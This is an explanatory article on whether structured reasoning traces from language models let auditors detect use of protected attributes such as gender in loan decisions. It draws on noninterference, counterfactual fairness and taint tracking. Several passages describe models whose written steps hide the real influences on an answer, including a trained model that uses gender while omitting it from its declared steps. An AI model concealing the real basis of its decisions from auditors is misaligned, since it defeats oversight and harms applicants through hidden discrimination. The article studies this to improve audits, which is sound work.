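# Can declared data flow in reasoning traces reveal the use of prohibited features?

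## What is a declared data flow, and what could it show?

A declared data flow is a step-by-step account, written by a language model as part of its answer, of what information it took in while reasoning and what it passed from each step to the next. Auditors are interested in this format because some decisions must not be based on certain facts. For example, if a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications and the law forbids the bank to consider an applicant's gender, an auditor could check whether the account lists gender as an input and whether any path leads from it to the decision. How much the auditor learns depends on how closely the account matches what happened inside the model.

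### Language models and their written reasoning

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a passage as a string of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It then picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers, often billions, which a training procedure adjusts until the model predicts real text well. Further training rewards answers that people or automatic checks approve of. Developers do not write rules for how the model should treat income or gender, so an auditor cannot find such rules by reading the code.

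Models often do better on hard questions when they write out some working first. The text between the question and the final answer is the reasoning trace. It can contribute to the answer because the model computes each token from the text before it, and can therefore use figures it wrote earlier in the trace. But that text also includes the question. If the question is whether to approve an application, the model still has the whole form in its input when it writes "approve" or "deny", including any fields that the trace never mentioned.

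A written reason need not be the real cause of an answer. A loan officer might turn someone down on a hunch, then write "insufficient income" on the form. Even if the income is low, the note is a poor guide to what the officer would have decided with the opposite hunch. *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* (Leng, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that plausible reasoning can likewise hide a bias in a language model's output.

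Their own results include a milder case in which the working was only loosely related to the answer. They gave a model medical formulas to calculate and ran the arithmetic in its traces through a Python interpreter. The arithmetic failed the check in 49% of the traces, yet the final answers were right 84% of the time in those traces and 83% of the time in the others. Some of the failures may have been trivial, since the scoring accepted numerical answers within a small margin of the target. On a second task, where the model had to apply a list of clinical rules, the working was much more closely related to the result. Traces with one evaluation step for each rule ended in a right answer 47% of the time, compared with 21% for the other traces. The link between trace and answer can therefore be strong or weak, and a reader cannot tell which from the text alone.

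Training partly explains why reasoning traces can be flawed. Leng and colleagues note that if the reward depends only on the final answer, a flawed trace that reaches the right answer gets the same reinforcement as a sound one.

### From prose to declared flow

Most reasoning traces are prose, which makes it hard to audit what information went into them. A sentence such as "the applicant seems dependable overall" doesn't list its inputs, so it might be based on the employment history, the college, or nothing in particular.

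Leng and colleagues trained a model to write its reasoning in a stricter, Python-like format. Each step has a name from a small, task-specific vocabulary, followed by its inputs and output. When one step's output appears among another step's inputs, a reader can draw an arrow from the first step to the second, and these arrows make up the declared flow. An auditor can query the trace with a short script, for example to check whether it contains five evaluation steps in a task with five rules.

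The trace resembles a computer program only superficially. In a program, a function receives only its inputs unless the programmer arranges otherwise, and the machine computes the output. In the trace, no machine runs the steps. The model writes each step's name, inputs and output token by token, as it would write prose, and a step may stand for any computation. The data flow is therefore "declared" in the sense that the model states which inputs a step used, and that statement could be true, incomplete or false.

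### Protected attributes, proxies and the law

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race or gender, that a rule forbids using in a decision. The list varies by law. For American lending, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), lists race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. It also covers income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of rights under consumer credit law. A statistically sound scoring system may use age as a predictor if it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them, but it may not use any of the other items.

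A proxy is a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. One example is the college a person attended, most clearly when that college admits only women.

Discrimination law separates two complaints, which American lawyers call disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, as when a lender demands a higher income from women than from men. Disparate impact occurs when a rule is the same for everyone but disadvantages one group more, without a legitimate reason. For example, suppose a lender requires ten unbroken years of employment from every applicant. Even if the lender never looks at gender, the rule will turn away more women if they have more often taken time out of work to raise children. Whether the rule is lawful depends on whether the lender can justify it and whether the law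 in that field recognises disparate impact.

Unequal effects and unequal treatment can each occur without the other. The ten-year rule has unequal effects but no unequal treatment. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Teuber and Beckert, 2023) illustrates the reverse with a small artificial program, which can be roughly translated into a lending example. A bank randomly sorts its applications into two equal piles, approves the women in the first pile and the men in the second, and rejects everyone else. Half of the women and half of the men get a loan, so approval rates are equal, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their gender had been different.

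As of late 2026, the second complaint, disparate impact, is contested in the United States, while the ban on disparate treatment stands. The CFPB stopped recognizing disparate impact in credit in July 2026, though lenders still may not deliberately use a neutral criterion as a proxy. Civil rights and community groups have sued over the change, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. In employment, the Justice Department has declared federal guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. The law firm Epstein Becker Green stresses in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that this opinion is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute, and another firm, Ogletree Deakins, says private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring such claims. European Union directives forbid both direct discrimination and unjustified indirect discrimination,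 the EU's term for unequal effects. These bans cover race and sex in employment and in services such as loans, and in employment they also cover religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation.

A declared flow helps an auditor assess the first complaint but hardly helps with the second. It describes how the bank reached one decision, and no single decision shows how approvals divide between men and women across a year's applications. To check the ten-year rule, an auditor needs the bank's totals and could do without the traces. The totals wouldn't expose the two piles, because they show nothing unusual and the wrong lies in how the bank reached each decision.

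Teuber and Beckert check whether ordinary software uses a protected attribute in a loan decision by borrowing a method from computer security, where researchers have long studied whether a secret, such as a password, can influence what a program shows to outsiders. They treat the protected attribute as the secret and the loan decision as what outsiders see. The property they want is noninterference, which means that changing the forbidden input, with all else fixed, leaves the output unchanged. Existing tools can sometimes prove this from a program's code, as they show for a small program that decides on the credit score alone. A language model has no comparable code. Whoever holds its billions of numbers can inspect them, but they aren't labelled "income" or "gender". A trace with named steps and stated inputs looks much more like the code these tools can analyse, which raises the hope that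 an auditor could use the trace in place of code.

### A loan application in four steps

One small case will serve throughout. A person applies for a loan, and the bank passes the application to a language model with the instruction to reason in named steps. The application has five entries: the applicant's gender, the college they attended, a monthly income of 4,000, monthly debt payments of 1,200, and an employment history. The bank may not use gender. The model writes this trace:

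```
ratio(1200, 4000)            returns 0.30
summarise_history(history)   returns "stable"
weigh(0.30, "stable")        returns "acceptable risk"
decide("acceptable risk")    returns "approve"
```

The first step divides the debt payments by the income and shows that 30% of the applicant's monthly income goes to existing debts. The second summarizes the employment history in one word. In the third, the model uses the ratio and that word to judge the risk, and in the fourth it uses that judgement to make a decision.

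An auditor can read the declared flow backward from the decision. "Approve" came from "acceptable risk", which came from 0.30 and "stable". The 0.30 came from the income and the debt payments, and "stable" came from the employment history. The flow therefore starts from three of the five entries on the form, and no step takes the other two, gender and college, as inputs.

The auditor can verify only some of this independently. The auditor can confirm that 1,200 divided by 4,000 is 0.30, but can't check "stable" in the same way, because the trace contains no definition of a stable history and two experienced loan officers might disagree about the same record. "Acceptable risk" is also hard to check, because the trace contains no threshold for an acceptable ratio. In both places the model exercised something like judgement while the complete application, including gender, was still in its input.

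In the bank's trace, every step has a name, every value has a stated origin, and gender, the prohibited feature, does not appear. Does this show that gender played no part?

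## What does noninterference require of a decision?

Noninterference requires that the bank's model would have made the same decision if the form had given a different gender. The same must be true of every other form the model might receive.

### From shared computers to loan decisions

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) contains the original definition of noninterference. Its setting is a computer shared by many people, only some of whom have access to secrets. Those with access do not interfere with the others if, for every possible sequence of commands, removing the commands from people with access would not change the output the others see afterward. For example, if a colleague must learn nothing about what others do to a file that did not exist at the start, the colleague must keep getting the reply that there is no such file, even after someone has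 created it and filled it with text.

Earlier methods traced every route along which information could pass and chained the routes together. Goguen and Meseguer thought this left analysts with many cases that could never occur. They defined noninterference only in terms of what goes into a system and what comes out, so the definition applies equally to a computer, a paper-based office, or a mixture of the two.

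Teuber and Beckert apply it to decisions about people. Write P for the procedure that makes the decision, g for the protected attribute, and u for everything else the procedure takes in. P satisfies noninterference if

P(g1, u) = P(g2, u) for all g1, g2 and u.

In the bank's case, g is the applicant's gender and u is the rest of the form. The words "for all" make this a strict standard, because the model fails if it treats men and women differently on even one possible form.

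Teuber and Beckert apply the definition to three small credit programs. The first decides on the applicant's group alone and clearly fails. The second decides on the credit score alone and passes. The third uses both, with the applicant's age in decades as the group. It normally approves a score of 6 or more out of 10, but requires an 8 from the age of 60. Most applicants would get the same answer at any age, but someone with a score of 7 would be approved before 60 and rejected after, which is enough for the program to fail.

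A procedure may read a forbidden input and still satisfy noninterference, as long as the input doesn't affect the result. The German government publishes a program that calculates the tax employers deduct from wages. The program takes in the employee's religion because it also calculates church tax, and Teuber and Beckert wanted to know whether religion could affect the wage tax by mistake. Testing every combination of inputs was impossible, since 21 of the 35 inputs can be any whole number. An automated analysis of the code for the years 2015 to 2023 showed that religion does not affect the wage tax.

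Religion influences the church tax, so the verdict depends on which output the analyst examines. For the bank, the output that matters is the approval or denial. A letter that begins "Dear Ms Smith" also depends on gender, but it is harmless. Finding gender among the inputs of a declared step does not by itself establish a violation, because the model may have copied the entry without using it.

### Why one run cannot settle it

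The equation compares two runs of the procedure, one with g1 and one with g2, but a record of a single run gives only one side. Suppose a woman with a credit score of 9 applies and gets a loan. The score-only program would have approved her, and so would a program that approves all women and no men. Both programs would leave the same record: woman, score of 9, approved.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) turned this into a general distinction. Some rules apply to one run at a time. An auditor can check the rule "never write to the network after reading a file" by going through each run's log separately, and one bad log proves a breach. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, the paper's term for a requirement under which whether a run is acceptable depends on what happens in other runs. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the formal languages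 and algorithms researchers have since developed for such requirements.

Two runs of a deterministic program are enough to expose a breach. The auditor needs a counterfactual pair, meaning two versions of one case that differ only in the prohibited attribute, for which the program gives different decisions. Proving that no such pair exists is harder, because the decisions must match for every pair. One technique is self-composition. The analyst writes the program out twice in a row, renames the variables in the second copy, and gives both copies the same permitted inputs while letting the secret inputs differ. If the analyst can prove that the two copies always end with the same public output, the original program satisfies noninterference. Ordinary proof methods can handle this task because it involves only one run of the combined program.

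That proof needs code, but the bank's auditor has only a reasoning trace, which records one run. Its four steps give the model's declared route from this form to "approve". They don't show what the model would have done with the same form and the other gender. It might have summarized the same employment history as "patchy". A trace is "clean" if no declared path leads from the protected attribute to the decision. Even with a thousand clean traces, the auditor can directly compare two runs only if their forms happen to match in everything but gender. To draw a conclusion about a run that wasn't recorded, the auditor would need some reason to believe that the model would have taken the same steps, with the same results, whatever the gender.

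### When the model samples its answers

So far, P has given one answer for each input. But a language model picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so it may approve a form on one run and deny the same form on another. Two different decisions therefore no longer prove a breach. If the model approves a certain form 90% of the time regardless of gender, a run with "woman" and a run with "man" will disagree 18% of the time by chance.

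The solution is to compare probabilities instead of single decisions. In the version that Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, use, inputs that differ only in their secret part must lead to the same probability distribution over the outputs. For a loan decision d, this means that

Pr[P(g1, u) = d] = Pr[P(g2, u) = d] for all g1, g2, u and d.

A system that approves men with 90% probability and women with 85% probability on otherwise identical forms violates noninterference, even though most pairs of runs that differ only in gender will give the same decision. Tschantz and colleagues prove that a violation exists exactly when the secret input has a causal effect on the output with the other inputs fixed, so experiments can look for one.

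Alternatively, one can count the random draws as part of u, as Teuber and Beckert suggest. P is then deterministic again and the original definition applies, which is stricter than comparing probabilities. Suppose the bank with the two piles of applications instead tosses a fair coin for each applicant, approving women on heads and men on tails. Everyone has a 50% chance of approval, so the probabilities match, but with the result of the coin toss fixed, a change of gender would reverse every decision. An outside auditor rarely controls a language model's random draws, so comparing probabilities is usually the practical option, although it would not detect this bank's use of gender.

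### Equal treatment and equal approval rates

Noninterference guarantees equal approval rates if the attribute is statistically independent of the other inputs, u, so that u has the same distribution in every group. Teuber and Beckert prove this. The approval rate of group 1 is the total probability of the values of u for which P approves a member of group 1. P approves a member of group 2 for exactly the same values because of noninterference, and each value is equally probable in both groups because of independence, so the two approval rates are equal.

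The bank with the two piles shows that the reverse does not hold. In Teuber and Beckert's original version, where u corresponds to the pile, g and u are each independently 1 or 2 with equal probability, and P approves exactly when g = u.

Another of Teuber and Beckert's programs is closer to what a lender might do. Applicants ask for amounts from 1 to 10, all equally common. One gender can get only small loans, up to 5, and the other only larger ones. Approval rates are 50% for both, so a regulator who collects only these rates would find no disparity, even though half the applicants are denied large loans solely because of their gender.

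### When a permitted input carries the attribute

Real application forms rarely meet the independence condition. Suppose the bank approves everyone from one college and nobody else, and 80% of group 1 but only 30% of group 2 went there. Noninterference holds because changing only the group on a form never changes the decision, yet the bank approves 80% of group 1 and 30% of group 2.

An outsider who hears that someone got a loan can make a decent guess at that person's group, because 73% of successful applicants belong to group 1 if the groups are the same size. But the outsider could have made the same guess from the person's college, and the decision adds nothing to it. Noninterference concerns only what the decision reveals beyond what the permitted inputs already reveal. Goguen and Meseguer's approach excluded from the start anything people can infer, by logic or statistics, using information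 they are allowed to have.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposes a standard that does catch the college rule. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group and had the rest of the form changed as a result. Working out those changes requires a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each fact about a person arises from other facts and from unobserved background factors.

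In the calculation for the college rule, each person has a background factor b, which stands for the obstacles they met on the way to college and is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Members of group 1 attend the favoured college if b is below 0.8, and members of group 2 if b is below 0.3, which reproduces the 80% and 30% attendance rates. Now take a member of group 1 who got a loan.

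1. Work out what the facts imply about the background. This person attended the college, so b is below 0.8.
2. Change the group to 2 in the equations.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the group. The person would now have attended only if b is below 0.3, and the probability of that is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%.

The rule is not counterfactually fair because the bank is certain to approve this person but would have rejected them with a probability of 62.5% if they had been in group 2.

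The two standards disagree because noninterference holds the college fixed, whereas counterfactual fairness holds b fixed and lets the college change. Teuber and Beckert show that this is the only difference for yes-or-no decisions. If we combine the causal model and the decision procedure into a single program that takes the group and the background factors as inputs, the procedure is counterfactually fair exactly when the combined program satisfies noninterference.

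The two standards can even require opposite things. Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. People of a certain race also tend to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. Teuber and Beckert give a similar numerical example, in which engine power equals 3 × gender + 8 × aggressiveness, gender is coded as 0 or 1, and only aggressiveness causes accidents. Two drivers of different genders, each with an aggressiveness of 0.5, then have engines of 4 and 7. A surcharge on engines above 5 would apply to only one of them, although they are equally risky.

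To correct this, the insurer has to use gender to subtract the 3 points that come from it. The correction makes the rule counterfactually fair, but the rule then violates noninterference, which it satisfied when it used engine power alone. Regulation B would bar a lender from making such a correction for gender.

Counterfactual fairness is also only as reliable as its causal model, and nobody can observe the same person in both groups. The equations in the college example assumed that a person has the same b in either group. On that assumption, the 50% of people with b between 0.3 and 0.8 would have received a different decision in the other group. If a person's b in one group were unrelated to their b in the other, the figure would be 62%, and other assumptions could push it as high as 90%. All of these assumptions fit the observed rates of 80% and 30%, and no experiment could distinguish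 between them.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, makes the same point in a dispute over whether the causal model is needed. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, had argued that counterfactual fairness is basically equivalent to equal approval rates, which anyone can compute without a causal model. Silva, who co-wrote the original proposal, replies with a counterexample in which each person is scored by how far they are from their own group's average, in units of that group's spread. If the underlying measurements follow a bell curve in each group, the scores have the same distribution in both, and any cut-off gives equal approval rates. But whether a particular person would have kept the same score in the other group depends on how that person's actual and hypothetical measurements are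 correlated, which no data can reveal. The counterexample is convincing, and it shows that the equivalence requires strong causal assumptions.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that before choosing equations, someone has to choose which alternative world to compare with the actual one. For example, they have to decide whether the applicant would have had the same career as a man. Noninterference doesn't require this choice, because the auditor changes one entry on the form and leaves the others as they are. This is easy to do and to explain to a court, but it leaves proxies for that entry unchanged.

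### Stated exceptions

Some programs cannot satisfy strict noninterference. A password checker, for example, reveals something about the secret by accepting the right password and rejecting others. Security researchers therefore allow declassification, a stated exception under which some secret information may reach the output. Goguen and Meseguer allowed for exceptions by attaching conditions to their rules. For example, a rule could bar a user's commands from affecting others unless someone with the authority to do so had first given permission. Regulation B similarly permits the use of age in credit scoring under certain conditions.

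Teuber and Beckert tried to build such exceptions into the definition, which they called restricted information flow. Someone first sorts all combinations of g and u into classes. The procedure must then treat (g1, u) and (g2, u) alike whenever they fall into the same class. The program with the higher cut-off from age 60 passes this test if one class holds applicants aged 60 and over with scores of 6 or 7, and the other holds everybody else. A lender might defend the exception by arguing that people near retirement need to repay faster. An auditor can at least see the exception and dispute it.

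A badly drawn exception can permit any program. Teuber and Beckert originally claimed that restricted flow guarantees equal approval rates within each class, then withdrew the claim in a correction after Marco Favier found a counterexample. It has two groups, A and B, and one permitted input, which is either true or false. One class contains (A, true) and (B, false), and the other contains (A, false) and (B, true). Two people from different groups with the same permitted input never share a class, so there is nothing to compare and every program passes, including the one in the counterexample, which accepts everyone in A and rejects everyone in B.

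### How much gets through

Noninterference either holds or fails, but an auditor may also want to know how serious a failure is. In computer security, one measure of a leak is how much it improves somebody's chance of guessing the secret. If three passwords are equally likely, a guesser with no other information has a one-in-three chance of naming the right one. After one login attempt, the chance rises to two in three, because the attempt succeeds a third of the time and otherwise leaves two candidates.

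Teuber and Beckert found that this measure works badly for fairness. If 98% of applicants belong to one group, naming that group is nearly always the best guess, and a program could reject the entire minority without making the guesser any more successful. They propose the fairness spread instead. For each value of u, they compute the difference in approval probability between the best-treated and worst-treated groups. They then average these differences over u, giving more weight to common values.

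The group-only program has a spread of 1, the maximum, and the score-only program has a spread of 0. The program with a higher cut-off for applicants aged 60 or over has a spread of 0.2 if all ten scores are equally common, because age affects the decision only at scores of 6 and 7. The spread rises to 0.3 if 30% of applicants score 6 or 7. The correction to the paper does not affect these figures.

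Teuber and Beckert also computed the spread with a causal model. In this model, the credit score is the applicant's income plus a ranking of their postcode, and people aged 60 and over tend to live in higher-ranked areas.

| Program | Score independent of age | Score depends on age through postcode | Same model, postcode held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Higher cut-off from the age of 60 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

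Under the causal model, the program that uses age is fairer, because its higher cut-off partly cancels the advantage that older applicants get from their postcodes. The order switches back if the analyst accepts postcode as a legitimate ground for the decision and holds it fixed. The bank's auditor has the same choice about college. A rule based only on college has a spread of 0 if the auditor holds college fixed, and 0.5 if the auditor holds only the background factor b fixed.

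## How do models declare the inputs and outputs of their reasoning steps?

In *Watch Your Steps*, Cohen and Cohen (2024) devised a format for explanations that a script could parse. The bank's four-step trace follows a simplified version of it. Their method, Program Trace Prompting, requires no retraining, since the model picks up the format from a few examples in its prompt.

### Worked examples as program traces

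Prompts for hard questions often include a few sample questions with worked answers in prose, which the model then imitates. This is known as chain-of-thought prompting. Cohen and Cohen kept the sample questions but rewrote each worked answer as the log that a Python program might print while solving the problem. In one of their tasks, the model has to judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For the sentence "Lionel Messi hit a home run", a trace in their format would look like this:

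```
Calling analyze_sentence('Lionel Messi hit a home run')...
...analyze_sentence returned ('Lionel Messi', 'hit a home run')
Calling sport_for('Lionel Messi')...
...sport_for returned 'soccer'
Calling sport_for('hit a home run')...
...sport_for returned 'baseball'
Calling consistent_sports('soccer', 'baseball')...
...consistent_sports returned False
Final answer: no
```

Here the declared flow leads from the sentence through both `sport_for` steps to `consistent_sports`.

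Cohen and Cohen wrote a small stand-in program for each task, called a mock, which only had to work on the examples in the prompt. The mock's version of `sport_for` looks up its answers in a short dictionary, while a complete version in ordinary Python would have to list the sport of every player and every turn of phrase. They ran the mocks to print the example traces and left the code out of the prompt.

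In place of the code, the model sees a stub for each step. A stub gives the step's name, the types of its inputs and output, and a short description of its job. The second step of the bank's trace might have this one:

```
def summarise_history(history: str) -> str:
    """Describe an employment history in one word."""
    ...
```

The three dots replace the code. The prompt ends with a new input and an instruction to predict what the program would print. The model then writes the whole log itself, including the returned values.

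### Accuracy and well-formedness

Cohen and Cohen tested whether the stricter format made the model reason worse. They used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks chosen because language models found them difficult, from spotting sarcasm to multi-step arithmetic. With one of Anthropic's Sonnet models, accuracy averaged 86.4% with program traces and 85.5% with prose. Some tasks changed more, with traces raising accuracy on arithmetic from 73.7% to 87.9% and lowering it on naming geometric shapes from 53.3% to 40.0%. Only five of the 23 differences were statistically significant, three of them in favour of traces.

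On six of the tasks, four small open models lost between 9 and 13 percentage points when they switched from prose to traces, while most of the strong models stayed within 3 or 4 points of their prose scores. These models date from 2024, but the pattern suggests that a model needs some spare ability to follow the format while solving the problem.

Nearly all the traces were easy to parse. The model never invented a step name, and 99.3% of its calls were well-formed, meaning that the line opening the call had a matching line closing it. Inputs and outputs almost always had the types specified in the stubs.

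A well-formed trace can still contain mistakes. Cohen and Cohen examined the traces that led to wrong answers and found that 78% contained a step with a wrong output, such as a `sport_for` step that assigns a soccer player to rugby. In the other 22%, each step looked right on its own, but the model had put the steps together incorrectly, most often by copying a value from the wrong place. The trace above would have this fault if `consistent_sports` took "cricket" as an input when no earlier step had returned it.

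For an auditor who follows the declared flow, a copying error of this kind is more serious than a wrong output, because it leaves a value with no stated origin. It is also easy to detect, since a script can look for inputs that match neither the question nor an earlier output. Faults in how the steps fit together were rare, appearing in 2.6% of traces, and more than four-fifths of them came from three tasks. They were more common in tasks where the sequence of steps varied a lot between problems, while the number of steps made almost no difference.

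Cohen and Cohen also tested whether steps depend only on their declared inputs, a separate matter from whether the trace parses or the answer is right.

### Training a model to write traces

Leng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with about 7 billion parameters, to use the format without examples in each prompt. In the first stage of training, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce sample traces. In the second, reinforcement learning, it wrote its own traces, and the training procedure made the highly rewarded ones more likely. They call the result a Semi-Structured Reasoning Model because the steps follow a strict syntax while the values inside them can be free text.

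The reward has two components, one for a correct final answer and one for following the format. Neither depends on whether a step's stated inputs are the ones the model used, so a trace can omit an influential input and still receive the full reward.

This could matter a great deal in lending. Suppose a bank trained such a model on its own past decisions, and its loan officers had been harder on women. The "correct" answers would include the officers' bias. A model that used gender to predict those answers but left it out of its steps would score better than one that ignored gender.

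### Audits as queries

Once a trace has named steps, a short query can audit it. Leng and colleagues call a query that looks for a specific pattern a structured audit. In their medical rule task, the model has to apply a list of clinical rules to a patient's notes, for instance by adding points for each risk factor. A script counts the rules and the steps that evaluate a rule, and flags the trace if the numbers differ.

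That check flagged 14.0% of the traces. Flagged traces reached the right answer only 21% of the time, against 47% for the rest, so a flag is a good reason to distrust an answer. A pass is a much weaker reason to trust one, because more than half of the traces that passed still ended in a wrong answer. These figures imply that the check caught only about a fifth of all the wrong answers.

A structured audit can only check for something that someone has thought to look for, so Leng and colleagues also tried typicality audits, which use a probabilistic model of step patterns across a collection of traces to find unusual traces. If nearly every loan trace runs from `ratio` to `summarise_history` to `weigh` to `decide`, a trace that goes straight from `ratio` to `decide` would stand out. Both types of audit helped flag probable errors in reasoning. But a typicality audit would be a poor way to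 detect discrimination, because a model that took gender as an input in every application would produce typical traces.

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, took procedural checks further by making models write their reasoning in a fixed set of elementary steps. They then used simple text-matching rules to compare each trace with a reference trace generated by a program. This exposed skipped cases, repeated work and final answers that contradicted the trace. They could make this comparison because each of their eight computational puzzles had a standard method of solution. There is no such reference trace for judging whether an employment history is "stable".

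All of these audits test whether the model wrote down the prescribed procedure. The bank could require a debt ratio, a summary of the employment history and a weighing of the two, and a script could quickly confirm that the trace contains all three. But the trace would pass even if the applicant's gender had changed the summary from "patchy" to "stable".

Leng and colleagues could test their audit by comparing flagged and unflagged traces because they knew the right answers. An audit for the influence of gender has no known right answers to check against. A model that uses gender may be just as accurate as one that doesn't, so accuracy can't show whether the audit is flagging the right traces.

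### Premises in place of inputs

In much of the work since 2025, models declare premises, which are statements that justify a step's conclusion. Premises are easy to confuse with inputs, which are the information a step used. A premise supports the conclusion whether or not the model used it.

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the model divide each step into premises, background assumptions and a conclusion. A language model translates these into formal logic, and a solver (a program that checks logical statements) tests whether the conclusion follows by checking whether denying it would contradict the premises and assumptions. If a step scores too low, the model rewrites its reasoning from that point. On one set of logic problems, this cut the share of steps that failed the check from 76% to 28% for Google's Gemini 2.5 and barely changed the accuracy of its answers.

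This would be of some use to the bank's auditor. "Acceptable risk" doesn't follow from 0.30 and "stable" alone, so the model would have to add an assumption, perhaps that a ratio below 0.35 is acceptable for anyone with a stable history. The auditor could then look for applicants to whom the model had applied a different threshold. But the solver checks only the logic, so its result would be the same if gender had inclined the model toward approval and the model had then chosen premises to justify it.

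Other researchers add the declarations after the reasoning is finished. *DAG-Math* (2025) prompts a model to list, for each step of a mathematical solution, the smallest set of earlier steps it directly needs. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) likewise defines a step's premises as the earlier steps that are necessary and sufficient for it, and has the step checked against those premises alone. Keeping the list short suits a search for mathematical errors but hinders an auditor looking for discrimination. Nobody needs an applicant's gender to justify the word "stable", so a careful annotator would leave gender out even if it had influenced the model.

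*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) also works from finished prose, which a language model translates into steps of four types: compute, assume, deduce and conclude. Ordinary code recalculates the computations and checks that every premise a step cites comes from the question or an earlier step. A language model judges the deductions that code cannot check. To reduce the risk that the translator overlooks a requirement the reasoning violated, a model extracts the facts and constraints from the question before it sees the reasoning. However, the declared dependencies are still one model's interpretation of another model's prose.

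### Types and paths

*Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) comes closer to checking data flow. GPT-5 writes its solution to an arithmetic problem as a small program in which each value has a type and, where relevant, a unit, so adding dollars to a number of apples is an error. Software draws a graph of the values and operations, leaves out any step that fails its type check, and issues a certificate only if a path leads from the numbers in the question to the answer. On 199 school-level problems with three attempts each, 87% of the certified attempts were right under the looser of two standards, compared with 41% of the rejected ones.

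Perrier's certificate shows that at least one legitimate path exists, and the bank's trace already has one. But the auditor needs to rule out an additional path from gender, and finding legitimate paths doesn't do that. Leaving out invalid steps is also risky here, because one of them might have used gender.

### Citations and templates

A model can also declare which passages of its input a claim rests on, and this allows a more searching test. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), each step comes with citations and, optionally, a degree of confidence. A separate verifier estimates the probability that the text supports the claim, first with the cited passages blacked out (p0) and then with the full text (p1). If the model's stated confidence is c, the method calculates

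required = KL(c, p0) and observed = KL(p1, p0),

where KL(a, b) = a log2(a/b) + (1 − a) log2((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures, in bits, how far probability a is from probability b. It flags the step if the observed figure is smaller than the required one. Say the model is 95% confident that the history is "stable", while the verifier puts the probability at 50% without the employment history and 60% with it. The confidence requires 0.71 bits of evidence and the history supplies only 0.03, so the step fails.

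Such a test can expose a citation that adds little support but not a missing citation, because it blacks out only the cited passages. The bank's trace never cites the gender entry, so that entry would stay visible to the verifier both times.

*Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) tested whether a model could tell, without running the tests, if two changes to a piece of software would produce the same test results. A template required the model to state its premises, trace what each test would do under both changes, and draw a formal conclusion. Accuracy rose from 78% to 89% on 170 difficult pairs, but the model took nearly three times as many steps. In a further set of 200 cases, some of the remaining errors arose because the model assumed what a function did without tracing it, despite the template, or guessed from the function's name. The template made the model more thorough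 on average, but a completed entry did not prove that the model had done the tracing.

Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose an even fuller record, with fields for the claim, the evidence, the reasoning that connects them, and a verdict. They have not yet tested its performance. Like the premise formats, it records what supports a claim but not what information produced the claim.

*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group as Program Trace Prompting, keeps the stubs but changes how the steps run. Each stub can trigger a separate call to a language model that receives only part of the context, so the stated inputs limit the information available to the step.

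## How would a checker follow a protected attribute through a trace?

The auditor could follow the bank's four steps by eye, but would need a script to check thousands of applications. The script could use a method from computer security in which a programmer attaches a taint label to forbidden data, and the label passes to every value computed from that data. If the label reaches the output, the forbidden data may have influenced it.

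### The check, step by step

The script needs the application and the trace, and works as follows.

1. Label each field of the application. Gender gets the label "gender" and the other four entries get none.
2. Parse the trace into a table with one row per step, which holds the step's name, its arguments and its output.
3. Match each argument to the field or earlier output it came from.
4. Pass the labels forward. A step's output gets every label that any of its arguments carries.
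5. Inspect the decision. If it carries the label "gender", report the path that led there. If it doesn't, the trace is clean.

Parsing is easy, and Leng and colleagues already load their traces into such a table before auditing them. Cohen and Cohen's format complicates the tracking because steps can contain other steps. If `weigh` opened an inner step that took gender, the script would have to pass the inner step's label to the output of `weigh`, even though gender was not an argument of `weigh` itself.

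The fourth instruction dates back to Denning (1976), which sorted information into security classes and gave anything computed from several values the combination of their classes. If each class is a set of labels, the combination is their union. The auditor can then follow several attributes in one pass, for example by adding a label for college if college seems to be a proxy for gender.

The table shows the result for the bank's trace and for two variants. In the first variant, `summarise_history` takes gender as well as the employment history. In the second, the trace starts with an extra step, `read_form(application)`, which takes the whole form and returns the three entries that the later steps use.

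| Output | Original trace | `summarise_history` also takes gender | Trace opens with `read_form(application)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | clean | clean | tainted |
| "stable" | clean | tainted | tainted |
| "acceptable risk" | clean | tainted | tainted |
| "approve" | clean | tainted | tainted |

In the first variant, the script reports a path from gender through `summarise_history` and `weigh` to `decide`. The path is a reason to investigate but does not prove a violation, since the model may not have used the entry.

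### Matching values to their sources

The third instruction can be hard to carry out when two fields contain the same value. Suppose the form codes gender as 1 or 2 and also gives the number of previous employers. If both fields contain 1 and a step takes "1" as an argument, the value alone doesn't show which field it came from. To be safe, the script could pass on the labels of every field containing that value. Alternatively, the bank could require the model to write the field's name next to the value, and the script could check that the two match.

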